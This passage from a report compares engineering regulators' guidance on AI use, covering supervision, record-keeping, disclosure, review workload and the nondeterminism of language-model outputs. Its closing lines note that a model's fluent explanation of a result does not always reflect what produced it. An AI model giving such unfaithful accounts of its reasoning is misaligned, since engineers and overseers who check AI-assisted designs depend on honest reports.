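Canada's provincial regulators tend to give more practical guidance. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's regulator, published the ten-page *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) eight days after the Texas letter. It is an advisory, but much of it explains how existing, binding bylaws apply to AI. Those bylaws already required a documented risk assessment for all professional work, documented checks, direct supervision of delegated work, and, for high-risk work, an independent review by another professional.

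The documented checks for AI may include noting the tool's make and version, running a range of test cases through it, and recording the inputs and outputs. These resemble the checks on ordinary software that engineers adopted after earlier failures. Engineers may not need to document AI that only helped with the grammar of a report they then reviewed. If AI generated results or made design decisions, the engineer must document its use as fully as if the engineer had done the research or calculations personally. Firms and engineers must keep project records for at least ten years after the project ends.

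The regulator also addressed a case that the US texts leave out, in which a subordinate uses AI and a senior engineer takes responsibility for the result. The senior engineer must apply the same standard of care as if they had used the tool themselves. In practice, this means asking junior staff whether they used AI, since a supervisor who does not know a tool was used can hardly check for its typical mistakes.

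The advisory is less convincing where it sorts AI into static and dynamic systems. It defines a static system as one that is locked after training and gives identical outputs for identical inputs. A dynamic system keeps learning, so engineers may need to validate its output at each use. A chatbot fits neither description well. Its developer may have locked the model months ago, yet it can still give different answers to the same question, because generating text usually involves some randomness. Engineers and Geoscientists BC warned elsewhere in the advisory that some AI systems vary in this way, but an engineer who relied on the definition might test a chatbot once, classify it as static and stop checking.

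Ontario's licensing body, PEO, later adopted the British Columbia advisory as a guideline. It told practitioners in an added note to consult Ontario's statutes, regulations and code of ethics wherever the advisory refers to British Columbia's. This change matters because most of the advisory's authority comes from British Columbia's bylaws, so an Ontario engineer can't assume that the ten-year period or the independent review applies unless an Ontario rule requires it.

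In its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, by confirming that they are accurate and appropriate. APEGA also says that engineers who lack the training or experience to understand the risks and limits of AI tools should not use them.

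The comparison with a lookup table is a good argument that engineers must still check AI output, but it is a rather poor guide to how much checking is needed. Once an engineer has confirmed that a printed table of steel sections is correct, every later reader can rely on it, but one correct answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that the next one will be correct. APEGA's actual requirement still covers this, because the engineer has to confirm the particular result.

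APEGA also requires licensed engineers who develop AI products to authenticate and validate those products under the same practice standard that governs drawings and reports. Most of the other regulators wrote only for users of AI, and British Columbia's regulator expressly excluded developers.

Newfoundland and Labrador has the most detailed text, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). The regulator's board approved it in May. Before using an AI tool, engineers must review its documentation, assess whether it suits the task and get training if they need it. They must verify its output independently, keep auditable records, and disclose the use of AI where it materially influences a deliverable. Firms must approve tools, audit them regularly and set up quality assurance for their output.

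PEGNL expects different evidence for different types of tool. Engineers who use a custom or in-house model must be able to show where the data came from, how they checked it and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. Developers of large language models rarely disclose their training data, so engineers who use a tool built on one must instead show that the provider is reputable and has published the tool's limitations, that the tool suits the work, and that they reviewed the output more thoroughly to compensate. This concession is practical, because demanding the full history of the training data would in effect ban most commercial assistants.

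Other parts of the guideline are less carefully drafted. PEGNL lists compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 among the minimum steps for verifying a tool, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a program sizes beams correctly. British Columbia's regulator had mentioned the standard only as something firms might find useful. PEGNL also lets engineers verify output by "traditional methods or professional judgment", so an engineer who looked at a drawing and thought it seemed right could claim to have used judgment.

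PEGNL took some of its text from older guidance on software. Its warning about the engineering principles hidden inside a program closely follows PEO's 2011 guideline.

### The texts compared

| Source | Binding force | Review of output | Competence | Records | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Advice that cites binding rules | Check that it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles | Needed for the project before using AI | None specified | None specified |
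| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidelines that rest on a binding rule | Review work in progress and final product; be able to reproduce output | Needed for the project before using AI; know the tool's limits | All inputs, methods, tool assessments and validation | None specified |
| NCEES statement 6.10 | Not binding unless a state adopts it | Independent checks before use | No practice outside competency; continuing education | Methods, data sources and assumptions | No duty to tell clients |
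| ASCE | Society policy | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Advisory that applies binding bylaws | Documented checks; independent review if high-risk | In the field and in recognising AI's risks | In proportion to AI's role; kept at least 10 years | No explicit rule; consider sharing risks with client |
| APEGA | Practice notice; existing standards apply | Confirm that results are accurate and appropriate | Understand the tool's risks and limits | None specific to AI | Clients should be advised about emerging technologies |
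| PEGNL | Guideline; not following it could lead to discipline | Independent verification; more review for language models | Understand the tool; train if necessary | Tool, version, role of AI, validation and sources | Required where AI materially affects the work |

The column on competence combines two duties. Texas, North Carolina, NCEES and British Columbia all tell engineers to stay within the fields they know, the rule NSPE's panel applied to the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM. Alberta and Newfoundland and Labrador focus on whether engineers understand the tool, and presumably cover competence in the field in their general codes. Starting a client's plans on an unfamiliar tool, as Engineer A did, would be a fault under the Newfoundland guideline if the engineer had not read the tool's documentation or assessed its suitability, even if the plans came out well.

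The regulators also differ on how deeply an engineer must understand the result. North Carolina expects engineers to be able to reproduce it. British Columbia expects them to understand the system's reasoning where safety or the environment is at risk. PEGNL accepts that engineers often cannot inspect a language model and asks for more review instead.

Records matter most when somebody disputes the work. An engineer in Texas might check an AI-generated foundation design thoroughly, keep no notes and seal it. If the client complains two years later, the engineer will struggle to prove they checked it, especially if the software has changed and no longer produces the same design. Insurers may press for records before the boards do. Legal 500 notes that liability insurers are examining how design firms use AI and may ask for evidence of how a firm checks it.

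British Columbia's regulator has the most sensible rule on records of those compared here, because the records it requires depend on what the tool contributed. North Carolina's requirement for all inputs would produce a large file for every project, and no one would read most of it. The Texas approach adds no work unless a problem arises.

The texts differ most on whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. Only PEGNL made disclosure mandatory. The US boards discussed here impose no duty to tell the client, which agrees with the formal conclusion of NSPE's panel in Case 24-2. British Columbia's regulator said it had no explicit requirement, but asked engineers to consider sharing the risks with the client and to check what the contract requires. Alberta's notice quotes a general ethics guideline under which engineers should advise clients and employers about emerging technologies.

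PEGNL required disclosure of AI use in three passages, with a different threshold in each. In one, every report or professional document that involved AI must include traceable references to the tools, their sources and the verification. In another, engineers must disclose AI use only where it materially influences a deliverable. In a third, they must inform clients whenever AI influences a project's outcomes, timelines or costs, "ensuring informed consent".

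Suppose an engineer writes a report alone and uses AI only to correct the grammar. The first passage would require the engineer to mention the tool, but the second probably would not. If the same tool cut a week from the schedule, the third would require the engineer to tell the client, even though the tool had changed nothing technical. The materiality test appears twice in the guideline, including among its guiding principles, and is probably the one PEGNL meant to apply generally. The guideline also refers to consent. A client can give informed consent only before the engineer uses the tool, so a footnote in the finished report would come too late.

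Under any of the three, Engineer A would have had to tell Client W, since AI had drafted both the report and the plans.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

Article 13 of Italy's Law 132/2025 limits AI in the professions to a supporting role and requires professionals to inform their clients about it, according to Mondaq's *When Mathematicians Push Back*. If the law covers engineers, as the reference to professions suggests, Italian engineers have a firmer legal duty than anyone subject to the North American texts.

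Engineers Europe, the federation of national engineering associations, has only offered advice. Under its *Advice Note on AI* (July 2026), engineers remain responsible for the final decision and must make sure that AI-assisted results meet the same ethical and safety standards as traditional work. The federation wanted engineers who use AI to stay competent, protect the public and keep its trust, without discouraging them from using it.

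In the United Kingdom, engineers' professional duties depend largely on the codes of the institutions they join. The Engineering Council regulates the profession under a Royal Charter and keeps the national register. It and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a revised *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026). IGEM's *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles* explains that the statement underpins the institutions' codes of conduct. One of its five principles is responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. CIBSE's *Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering relaunch Statement of Ethical Principles* describes this as a proactive approach to sustainable and ethical innovation. This broad principle could support a complaint about careless use of AI, but it does not specify which checks an engineer should make.

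The Engineering Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) supports the appropriate use of AI by students, education providers and engineers applying for professional registration. More specific guidance comes from individual institutions. The structural engineers have their companion guide on language models, and CIBSE, the building services engineers' institution, published a position statement on the opportunities, risks and safeguards of AI in November 2026 (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*).

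### Has any board disciplined an engineer over AI?

There is no well-known case of a licensing board disciplining an engineer over AI-assisted work, but one could have gone unnoticed. Each board publishes its own orders, the press seldom reports them, and a board could punish an engineer for sealing AI-generated plans without mentioning AI.

Boards already bring charges against engineers who seal work they did not supervise. EIN Presswire's *The Nevada Connection* (2019) describes an engineer who sealed structural documents for a firm that was not authorised to practise in Oklahoma. On one project, the engineer signed the cover sheet of the calculations the same day someone made contact about the drawings and calculations. In a settlement with Oklahoma's board, the engineer admitted that the designs or calculations for five projects had not been prepared under the engineer's direct control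 and personal supervision. If a program had produced those documents instead of a firm, the board could still have charged the engineer with sealing without responsible charge, but not with helping an unauthorised firm to practise.

Lawyers have fared worse over their use of AI. In August 2026 the US patent office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney over citations that AI had invented. The false citations were to the record of the disputed patent, not to earlier cases, according to *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026). A federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months for filing a brief with AI-invented material and making false statements to the court about using AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then imposed a matching suspension in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026). The lawyer denied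 knowingly misleading the court.

The difference probably has more to do with how easily errors are detected than with how carefully the two professions work. A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent who is paid to find fault with it, and anyone can check whether its citations exist. An engineer's drawings go to a client and perhaps a building department. Someone who finds an error in them usually asks for a revision, as Client W did, and no board hears about it. Other errors may stay hidden in a structure for decades.

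Alberta's regulator, APEGA, will handle complaints about an engineer's use of these tools like any other complaint. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the complaints committee will look for evidence of the engineer's verification, oversight and transparency, in proportion to the type of tool, and for where the data came from or how the engineer assessed the vendor. An engineer there who kept no records would therefore have difficulty answering a complaint, even if the design was sound. The province's regulator, PEGNL, adds that engineers cannot blame software for their results or use it as a defence in discipline proceedings.

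### New Jersey's bill

New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4731* (2026), a bill introduced on 10 March, would direct the state's Division of Consumer Affairs to write a model policy on generative AI for the professions it oversees, including engineering. Each licensing board would then have to adopt the policy as a rule, with whatever changes its profession needs. These rules would be binding, unlike most of the US texts.

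As of autumn 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill. It had passed two Assembly committees, on science and technology and on regulated professions, and was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to Mondaq. As introduced, it gave the division three months to write the model policy and the boards up to six more to adopt it. Later descriptions give longer periods. *Uncharted Waters* (Donlon and Peterpaul, 2026), an article by two Assembly members, one of them a prime sponsor, mentions six months for the model and nine for the boards.

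The first rules would skip the state's usual procedure for public notice and comment, so engineers would have little chance to point out an impractical requirement before it took effect. The rules would expire within a year unless the division and the boards readopted them through the usual procedure.

The bill's definition of generative AI also fits engineering badly. It covers systems that are trained on data and "designed to simulate human communication" through text, audio or visual means. A chatbot that drafts a groundwater report clearly qualifies. A program that lays out pipes or sizes beams may not, unless a drawing counts as visual communication, yet Engineer A's drafting tool could have done more damage than the report software. The system must also generate its output with limited or no human oversight. According to Mondaq, this could refer to how the system produces an answer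 or to how the professional uses it. On the second reading, the rules would not apply to an engineer who supervised the tool closely.

The bill doesn't define a violation or set penalties, so each board would enforce its version with its existing powers. According to Mondaq, one model is unlikely to suit physicians, pharmacists and engineers, because a policy general enough for all of them may be too vague to guide any. The engineering board could borrow from North Carolina or the Canadian regulators when adapting the model, but it would have only a few months and might just replace "licensee" with "engineer".

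## What does supervising an AI tool involve in practice?

Boards and societies agree that an engineer must stay in responsible charge of AI-assisted work, but NSPE's own texts conflict over when the engineer has to take part. Case 90-6, NSPE's 1990 opinion on CADD, let engineers seal plans that other people had prepared, provided the engineer checked them "in some detail". Under NSPE's position statement on responsible charge, an engineer who reviews documents after preparation, without involvement in the design, does not have responsible charge. If an AI tool produces a complete drainage design in ten minutes and an engineer spends two days checking it, the check is detailed enough for Case 90-6, but the engineer does not have responsible charge under the position statement because they had no part in the design.

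### Why a careful check may not be enough

The conflict is narrower than these two phrases suggest. In the same 1990 opinion, NSPE's panel also required that the engineer "carefully directs, controls and reviews" the material, so checking it was not enough. Even in Case 91-8, where an engineer certified site investigations after a careful review, the technicians followed procedures that the engineer's firm had set, and NSPE's panel described them as working under the engineer's direct supervision.

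Case 20-2, about the underground utility lines, shows that reviewing drawings is not enough to justify sealing them. The public agency argued that Engineer A could seal the drawings after preparing and reviewing them. NSPE's panel accepted that the firm had prepared the drawings under Engineer A's direction, but found that sealing them would be unethical because the agency's staff had chosen the repair method for each segment. To seal them ethically, Engineer A would have had to direct the design as well as the drafting.

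When NSPE's panel restated its older opinions in Case 20-2, it made them stricter. It wrote that an engineer may seal drawings by a supervised engineer after having "directed the design and then reviewed the drawings in detail". In 1990 the panel had approved of sealing plans checked in "some detail", and had mentioned direction only in its general summary. The panel quoted the position statement only in a footnote, but its restated standard differs little in practice from the statement's. An engineer who wants to be safe under both should take part in the design and check the result.

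Monitoring the work may not be enough either. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping*, Engineer M had monitored the progress of an equipment design and knew who had completed each portion, but the panel thought reasonable questions about design responsibility remained.

If an AI tool chooses the repair method for each pipe and an engineer confirms only that the drawings match those choices, the engineer is in much the same position as Engineer A. But the agency had the authority to decide, and Engineer A's firm made whatever revisions it directed. An AI tool has no such authority, so an engineer can reject any of its choices. The engineer can therefore gain responsible charge in a way Engineer A could not, as long as the engineer makes the decisions rather than only checking the drawings.

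A program probably cannot be one of the "others" to whom the position statement lets engineers leave decisions. *Seven Questions On AI* (2024), by the engineering firm SGH and the law firm Donovan Hatem, points out that AI is not a person and so cannot legally assume professional responsibility for a design. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Direct Supervision* (2023) likewise defines a subordinate as an "individual". On that reading, the engineer must personally make every engineering decision, which sounds impossible for a set of plans containing thousands of choices.

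British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, requires a supervising engineer to have considered the relevant issues, and to have reviewed and approved each decision and the reasons for it. The engineer does not have to make each decision actively, because codes and standards that the engineer has accepted can settle much of the detail. The regulator wrote this about human subordinates, but it seems to apply equally well to tools. For example, an engineer could let a program space pipe supports according to an accepted standard, but would have to decide which pipes to replace.

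### Seven steps

A final review alone does not satisfy British Columbia's regulator. Engineers and Geoscientists BC reasons that an engineer can direct work by being involved at the start, but can monitor it only by staying aware of it throughout. PEO's *Assuming Responsibility and Supervising Engineering Work Guideline* (2018) adds that the engineer should write a supervision plan before the project begins. Neither regulator had AI in mind, but together with the newer AI guidance their advice suggests seven steps:

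1. Define the problem and its limits, including the codes that apply and the decisions the tool must not make.
2. Choose a tool and test it on problems with known answers.
3. Approve the assumptions before the tool bases a design on them.
4. Stop at intermediate stages and change the work where necessary.
5. Check the output against the codes and the site conditions.
6. Record the decisions and the reasons for them.
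7. Seal the documents or reject them.

In Case 24-2, Engineer A entered a client's information into an unfamiliar drafting tool and gave the resulting groundwater plans a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features.

Engineer A could most easily have prevented the missing features at the first step, by listing everything the local regulations required. PEO asks supervising engineers to document the accepted codes and standards for each project and explain them to subordinates. At this stage, Engineer A should also have obtained the client's consent to the upload.

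At the second step, PEGNL expects engineers to vary the inputs and try problems with known answers to learn where the tool fails. Engineer A could have run a small published design through the software, then changed the location to one with different safety rules. If the plans had stayed the same, the tool was probably ignoring those rules. The same trial might have revealed that the dimensions in its plans did not always agree. But passing such a test is only limited evidence that the tool is reliable, because a small change in the input can cause an unexpectedly large change in the output, as Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns.

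The third step matters most for faults that the client could not have seen. Suppose the plans included a trench to intercept contaminated groundwater. The flow into it is roughly Q = KiA, where K measures how easily water moves through the soil, i is the slope of the water table and A is the area the water flows through. With a slope of 0.01, an area of 200 square metres and a textbook K of 5 metres a day, the flow is 10 cubic metres a day. If site tests gave a K of 20, the real flow would be 40, and pumps sized for 10 could let most of the contaminated water past. The drawings might still have consistent dimensions and every required safety feature. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and would probably have questioned the textbook value, but only if the tool listed its assumptions or Engineer A asked for them.

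Intermediate stages are harder to arrange with a tool that may go from the client's information to finished plans in a single run, so the engineer has to create them. Engineer A could have asked for the layout alone, corrected it, and only then had the tool generate the details and specifications. North Carolina's binding rule, reproduced by the legal site Justia, requires an engineer to "have and exercise" the authority to change, reject or approve work in progress. An engineer who could have intervened but never looked had that authority but did not exercise it. When a run takes minutes, frequent check-ins mean little, so the engineer should set stopping points at the decisions that matter rather than at regular intervals.

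Engineer A adjusted some elements to suit the site, and those adjustments may have caused some of the misaligned dimensions. If someone moves a tank by hand, the dimensions on related sheets may not change. A check at the fifth step therefore has to come after the last change. Adding up the dimensions along each line and comparing the total with the overall length would have been tedious, but it would probably have caught these errors.

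Engineers who check an AI tool's output against a building code need to read the code itself. Legal 500 describes a building study in which a language model combines the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites, without qualification, a provision that the adopted edition does not contain. No one is assigned to trace the citation, so the error ends up in a sealed set of documents. Engineer A faced a similar risk with local safety rules. Asking the drafting tool whether its plans complied would have been a poor substitute for reading the regulations.

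For the sixth step, advice differs on how much to write down. North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors guidelines call for records of all data inputs. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an ACEC Research Institute study for US engineering firms, interviewed 21 people, who generally thought that engineers should document their judgment, not every interaction with AI. The study did not try to measure opinion across the profession, but the interviewees' view is sensible. A note that the tool assumed a K of 5, that site tests gave 20 and that Engineer A changed the value on a certain date is better evidence of responsible charge than a long log of prompts. Legal 500's version is similarly brief and covers the tool's contribution, the test, the source, the person who checked and the result. Without any such note, an engineer in North Carolina would have difficulty demonstrating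 responsible charge, and the state's rule puts the burden of doing so on the licensee.

In the last step, engineers must be able to reject the work and do it another way. PEO applies a strict test to engineers who take responsibility for designs from outside Ontario. They need clear authority and enough information to redo substantial portions, make any necessary revisions and, if required, redesign the whole project. An AI-generated design also comes to the engineer from outside, so the test applies well to it. Engineer A probably had the expertise to redo the plans, and rejecting them would at least have kept the faulty version from the client.

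### How far the comparison with an intern goes

NSPE's panel compared directing AI with directing an engineering intern. The comparison works well for the early steps, but less well for deciding how closely to check the work.

People normally need less supervision as they gain experience. Engineers and Geoscientists BC suggests discrete assignments, daily check-ins and frequent reviews for an inexperienced subordinate. It suggests broader tasks and fewer reviews later, but supervision must never stop. In one of its examples, an engineer who has worked with a technologist for more than 15 years may trust the technologist with more responsibility, but must still discuss the objectives and check key points and calculations.

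The engineer can relax a little in that case because the technologist's past work is good evidence about the next job, which the same person will do, remembering earlier corrections. An AI tool's record is weaker evidence because the supplier may replace the model between projects, and a correction made on one job may not affect the next. A firm can save the correction in the tool's standing instructions, but somebody has to write it there and test that it works.

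A supervisor can also judge roughly what an intern knows from the intern's education. Someone with a degree in environmental engineering has probably studied groundwater flow but may never have read the local plumbing code. An AI tool's gaps are harder to predict. It may do a difficult calculation correctly and then omit a valve that any local technician would include. An intern who misread a code would most likely use an old edition or the wrong table, and experienced engineers know to look for that. An AI tool may combine two real provisions into one that doesn't exist, which engineers have had less practice looking for. The ACEC Research Institute expects this problem to get worse as AI improves, because the obvious errors will disappear while subtle ones remain in convincing work.

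A supervisor can question an intern, and a good intern asks questions too. If the client's data omits the depth of a pipe, the intern will probably ask for it, while a drafting tool may fill in a typical value without asking. Engineers and Geoscientists BC considers it unacceptable to assume that a quiet subordinate has had no problems, and a tool's silence is even weaker evidence that there were none. Many AI tools will answer questions about their output, but the engineer still has to check the answers.

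A current AI system may well calculate more accurately than a first-year graduate, draw on more codes and work as consistently on the thirtieth sheet as on the first. Comparing the tool to an intern can therefore make an engineer too suspicious of its calculations and not suspicious enough of its assumptions. APEGA's comparison with calculators and lookup tables doesn't imply that the tool can share responsibility as a colleague would, but it gives the engineer no reason to set limits or intervene partway through the work. Engineers probably do best to give instructions as they would to an intern while accepting, as with a calculator, that every decision is their own.

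### Forty sheets a day

An intern also works slowly enough for a supervisor to keep up. If an AI tool produces 40 drawing sheets a day and an engineer needs 30 minutes to review each one properly, a day's output takes 20 hours to review. An engineer who did nothing else for eight hours could review 16 sheets, leaving 24 unchecked. After a five-day week the backlog would be 120 sheets, or 60 hours of review. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the time needed to set the problem, test the tool and approve assumptions.

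The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had the same difficulty with human staff because there were too many projects to check each design in detail. NSPE's panel could suggest that the licensed engineers who had prepared the plans seal their own segments, but a program cannot hold a licence, so that remedy is unavailable here. The panel's 1990 argument that the Code must not impose an impossible standard also applies less well to AI tools, because large firms have to delegate work but do not have to run a drafting tool at 40 sheets a day. If engineers cannot meet the standard at that speed, the firm can slow the tool down.

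Sampling is one way to reduce the work. *Key elements of the professional standard*, from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), requires surveyors to assess high-volume AI outputs through "randomised dip samples". The standard took effect on 9 March 2026 (RICS Construction Journal, 2026). If the engineer randomly picks 16 of the 40 sheets and one sheet has a fault, the chance of picking that sheet is 40%. If the same fault appears on eight sheets, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 99%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to find a mistake the tool repeats than a dangerous one that appears only once.

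Checking only a sample of the sheets is also hard to reconcile with sealing them all, because the sheets outside the sample have had no review. The 1990 panel approved of sealing plans that the engineer had checked, not similar plans. An engineer could reasonably sample thousands of machine-sorted inspection photographs to decide whether to rely on the sorting, but sealing 24 drawings unseen looks much more like plan-stamping.

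Grading the review by risk is more promising. Legal 500 recommends basing the extent of review on how hard the output is to check and what could happen if it is wrong. In eight hours, the engineer could give ten critical sheets 30 minutes each and the other thirty 6 minutes each. But the six-minute reviews might become the "limited, cursory" review that the New Jersey Administrative Code (*N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*) lists among the signs of inadequate supervision. They are defensible if those sheets only repeat details the engineer has already approved, but not if the sheets contain new decisions. The engineer must also decide which sheets get more review, because at Sleipner the software selected the locations for manual checks and never selected the wall that failed.

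Independent review by a second engineer is valuable, and Engineers and Geoscientists BC requires it for high-risk work. But it adds hours and doesn't give the first engineer responsible charge. If two engineers each read the finished sheets, both are reviewing the design after it has been prepared. The firm would do better to divide the design among three engineers, each directing, checking and sealing a part. Together they would have 24 working hours a day, enough for the 20 hours of review but with only four left for everything else.

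Automated checks could save the most time. For one engineer to cover all 40 sheets in eight hours, the checks would have to cut the review from 30 minutes a sheet to 12. A program can confirm that dimensions add up, that pipes on adjoining sheets meet and that every item on the engineer's list appears. NCSEA, the US council of structural engineers' associations, lists finding errors in drawings as a use of AI. An engineer who has chosen and tested such checks can rely on them much as on other verified software, and spend the 12 minutes on matters that need judgment. But a program that checks drawings against the design's own assumptions would miss the wrong K in the trench design. A second AI model may catch the error, unless it also uses the textbook value. For high-risk work, including structural design, PEGNL requires measures such as mandatory professional review, manual checks or redundancy.

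The remaining option is to produce fewer sheets. Engineers and Geoscientists BC gives the example of a senior geoscientist who has too many subordinates to supervise properly, declines to take on more, and suggests that the firm hire more professionals or turn down work. An engineer could likewise limit the tool to 16 sheets a day, or fewer to leave time for directing the design, though the firm may object if it based its fee on 40. Someone who used to draw two sheets a day by hand would still be working several times faster, so responsible charge reduces the tool's benefit but does not eliminate it.

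### When a subordinate used the tool

The engineer who seals the plans often did not run the AI tool and may not know that anyone did. Engineers and Geoscientists BC applies the same standard of care either way. According to NCSEA, some structural engineering firms have no policy on AI, and their employees often use personal chatbot accounts. A supervisor at such a firm may review a chatbot's design believing that a graduate produced it.

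Suppose a junior engineer submits a layout with pumps every 15 metres, and the supervisor asks why. A junior who chose the spacing can explain the calculation, even if it is wrong. If the spacing came from an AI tool and the junior only tidied the drawing, nobody in the firm decided on it. British Columbia's regulator requires the supervisor to approve the reasons for the spacing, and the supervisor cannot do that until someone works them out. Even a thorough review of the drawing may not reveal the problem, because 15 metres could be a plausible spacing.

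British Columbia's guide to supervision offers a useful precedent, in which an engineer authenticates roof trusses that a client's technicians design with software. In the unacceptable version, the engineer rarely contacts the technicians and has no software for an independent review. In the acceptable version, the technicians often consult the engineer, who reviews the completed designs in detail with suitable software. The engineer also has documented confirmation that the technicians are trained on the program and that adequate quality checks are in place. Engineers and Geoscientists BC thus expects the engineer to supervise both the technicians and their use of the software.

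The supervisor should have access to the AI tool and approve it before anyone uses it on the project. The junior engineer should mark which parts of the design came from the tool and which assumptions they changed. This takes a few minutes per drawing and lets the supervisor know where to look for decisions that no engineer has made.

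## Must the engineer be able to explain or reproduce the tool's result?

A supervisor who knows that an AI tool chose a pump spacing of 15 metres still has to decide whether to accept it. They could check that 15 metres works, find out why the tool chose it, or work out the spacing again without AI. Regulators in Texas, British Columbia and North Carolina each emphasise a different one of these.

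### Review, understand or reproduce

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors asks engineers to check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles, as they would for any other software. It does not ask them to know how the tool works. The argument for this standard is that how the spacing was calculated doesn't affect whether the pumps intercept the contaminated water. But an engineer needs something to compare a result with before calling it accurate, and the Texas board doesn't specify what. The analysis of the beam modelled with fixed ends was consistent with accepted principles throughout, but it still gave the wrong bending moment.

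Where safety or the environment is at risk, Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells engineers not to rely on AI output unless they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning" behind it. This is a good standard because an engineer who knows the reasoning behind a result can also tell where it stops being valid. For example, if the tool spaced pumps using a formula for sand, an engineer who knows that will reject the spacing on a clay site.

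Read literally, though, British Columbia's standard rules out large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, for most engineering work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of the things they do. The regulator probably didn't intend a ban, since most of its advisory explains how to use such tools properly. It also distinguishes explainability, which concerns the mechanisms inside a system, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means for the system's purpose. An engineer can know what a 15-metre spacing will do to the groundwater without knowing which computations produced that figure.

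One question British Columbia's regulator lists for assessing risk is whether the engineers could have produced the same result by conventional methods. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further and expects engineers to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by the board's assistant executive director, shortens this to "Work must be reproducible without AI".

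The North Carolina requirement has a sensible purpose, since an engineer who could do the job without the tool probably knows enough to recognise a bad answer, and can still defend the design if the supplier withdraws the tool. But the board does not define "reproducing", and engineers cannot, in the strictest sense, reproduce much of the computer analysis they already rely on.

### Why nobody repeats a finite element analysis by hand

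The finite element model of the Sleipner platform had 23,000 blocks. Analyzing it required solving many thousands of simultaneous equations, which no engineer would attempt by hand. The profession accepts such analyses because the method is public and anyone can test a program on smaller problems with known answers.

In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the finite element solver in their AI design system on ten standard cases. The solver had to come within 1% of the textbook solution for simple beams, and within 2 or 3% of a separate program's result for most of the trusses, frames and continuous beams. It passed all ten, which is decent evidence that it will analyze the next frame correctly.

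North Carolina's wording allows this kind of evidence. It excludes AI programs but not other software, so an engineer could reproduce an AI tool's frame analysis with an ordinary finite element program.

### The same question, a different answer

Language models are harder to test because they may give different outputs for the same input. Engineers and Geoscientists BC distinguishes static AI, which developers lock after training, from dynamic AI, which keeps learning. Even a locked model's outputs can vary.

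In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company sent a locked model the same short prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Then 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, and eight gave it as New York City.

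The cause was rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that does the subtraction first gets 0.1. A busy server processes more users' requests together, which changes the order of some additions inside the model. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that word.

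When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the server's load, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. Variation in a language model's output is therefore avoidable, but an engineer who uses a commercial service usually has to accept the provider's choice. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero.

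Queens is in New York City, so that difference was harmless, but repeated runs can also differ in whether the answer is correct. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that the accuracy of models set to be deterministic varied by up to 15% across ten runs of the same tasks. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by reporting the success rate over ten runs of each problem, which was about 90% or better on every question. Even ten successes in a row would be limited evidence, because a tool that fails one run in twenty will pass ten consecutive runs about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

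Some systems vary less between runs. When Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero and repeated their single-pass designs, the designs' overall scores didn't vary. An engineer can measure how much a particular tool varies by repeating a few runs.

The model may also change between projects. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unannounced changes to commercial services alter their outputs over time, and recommends archiving the raw outputs. Ordinary engineering software changes too, but a firm that installs its own updates knows when to rerun its benchmarks. Engineers would be wise to assume that any commercial language model can change, even one its developer has locked, and to validate its output at each use.

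Much of this difficulty disappears if the language model writes a script and an ordinary program does the calculation. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) argues that engineers cannot rely on a language model alone for the numerical work of reliability analysis. That may underestimate the best current models, but the engineer can also read a script, save it and run it again in two years, even if the model would by then write a different one.

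### Do a model's stated reasons match its workings?

An engineer can ask a language model to explain a result and will usually get a fluent answer. Researchers have found that this answer does not always describe what produced the result.

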